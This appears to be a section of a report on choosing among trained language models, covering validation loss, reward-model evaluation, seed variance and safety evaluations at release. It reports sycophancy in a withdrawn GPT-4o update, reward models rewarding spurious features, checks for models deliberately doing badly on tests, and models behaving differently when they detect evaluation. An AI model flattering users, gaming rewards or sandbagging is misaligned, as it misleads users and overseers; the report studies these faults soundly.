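The validation loss results give some support to ordinary validation. When a model trained for too long on its fine-tuning examples, its loss on held-out data from the same source rose, even while its benchmark accuracy was still improving. Models with a higher loss gained less from subsequent reinforcement learning. However, the loss cannot be used to compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because each dataset has its own validation set.

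Accuracy on one attempt was still useful, since correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 are much better than chance. The candidates differed widely in how they were trained, so the high correlations for Pass@64 do not show that it can distinguish two models that differ only in their random seed, or two neighbouring checkpoints. The study also covers only maths, where a program can check the answers.

### Reward models

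Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between this accuracy and the quality of the model trained with the reward model.

The size of the gap depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers written by a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark was a good guide for this use.

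The benchmark was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Many of the reward models gave similarly good results, about level with the 60.3 achieved by a simpler training method, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on a different base from the language model did much worse, and even those with top benchmark scores often brought no improvement. The researchers recommend copying the training recipe of the best reward model instead of using its weights.

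A likely reason for the difference is that a fixed language model keeps writing the same kinds of answer, while reinforcement learning changes the answers to raise the reward. This training can itself cause a distribution shift by moving the language model towards answers unlike any in the benchmark. The reward model's accuracy on such answers is unknown.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is the list. The list is a spurious feature, like the grass behind the cows, and a language model trained with such rewards may learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies.

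Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that explain their choices. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to write a reference explanation for each pair and to judge whether the reward model's explanation matched it:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
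| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained the same language model once with Qwen3-14B and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

Across seven reward models, accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the final quality of the language model. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reason is also right, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. The published scores can be used to recalculate these figures without RRM-32B:

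| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, all seven | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy was therefore a fair guide among the other six, which were all versions of two closely related Qwen models. Its low correlations come from one reward model, and there was a warning of that model's failure in the stricter score but not in its accuracy. Such a warning is useful even if these failures are rare, but one failure is little evidence of how reliable the warning is.

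Studies from 2024 were also mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation, in a synthetic experiment, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. *It Takes Two* (2024) reports that better reward models helped up to a point and then made no further difference. But in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy was the measure that best predicted how much people liked the resulting language models. Scores from the low end of a reward model's range seemed to predict this better than its average score, possibly because a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This supports choosing reward models by something like worst-group accuracy.

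### Seeds

Training can be underspecified for larger models too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the seed affects harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with safety questions removed, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

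Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, copies of the Llama model that differed only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this range is noise, because the models' answers were partly random. If each answer were an independent draw, a score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five equally harmful models would typically span 4 to 5 points. The scores also varied when the researchers removed the randomness from the answers, so the copies did behave differently. A developer who tests one copy for safety and then retrains the model with another seed should test the new copy too.

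In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reported a similar problem with a much larger model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token, to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they repeated one recipe with three seeds:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Accuracy on logic | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
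|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 152 words |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. One difference held up because they had measured it on 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

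Three seeds are too few to measure the spread well. The 95% interval for its standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs are almost identical, so the pattern looks more like an occasional bad run than steady variation. Ordinary validation can help identify bad runs, as it did for Jordan's unstable BERT-large runs. A model that often leaves out the requested final line will probably do so on held-out questions too.

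All three models reasoned in Greek despite their different seeds, and the length of their reasoning varied little. A developer who cares mainly about the language of the reasoning can therefore rely on a single run more safely than one who cares about accuracy.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release the update.

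The offline tests, which covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, looked good on the whole. OpenAI had also tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

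OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on April 25. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on April 28 it began to restore the earlier version.

In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

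OpenAI also measured those ratings, among other things, in its user trials. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trials were a poor check on this fault. A larger trial of the same kind would have estimated approval more precisely without showing whether the model deserved it.

The case shows that a model can have a serious fault despite good scores and satisfied users, but not how often this happens. The testers were right about this update, but they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI's account does not record any such doubts. A test for sycophancy would have been firmer evidence than a general impression, and OpenAI said it would add one. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when user trials look good.

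### Safety evaluations as a condition of release

In 2026, developers' reports describe safety evaluations more as a minimum standard for release than as a way to rank candidates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model in June, rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic released the model, although a rule of choosing the one with the lowest alignment risk would have favoured an older model.

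Mythos 5, from the same month, also did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in alignment tests. Anthropic found that the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, too. The company addressed most of this by changing the model's instructions in its chat service, and left changes to training for later models. A developer may therefore respond to a poor safety result by adding safeguards around a model instead of choosing a different one.

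Evaluations can also limit who gets a model. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. High scores would normally favour a candidate, but here they counted against a general release. In September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

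Developers sometimes test several checkpoints for safety as well. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage about a sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of that model's dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from two unfinished checkpoints and the final model. Anthropic was checking whether the tests had worked properly, by looking for signs that the models had refused the tasks or deliberately done badly. The passage does not describe this as a way to choose between the checkpoints.

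As with other pass-or-fail checks, two candidates can pass the same safety test but differ in how safely they behave. A pass is also weaker evidence if the model detects signs of a test, because it may then behave differently in use.
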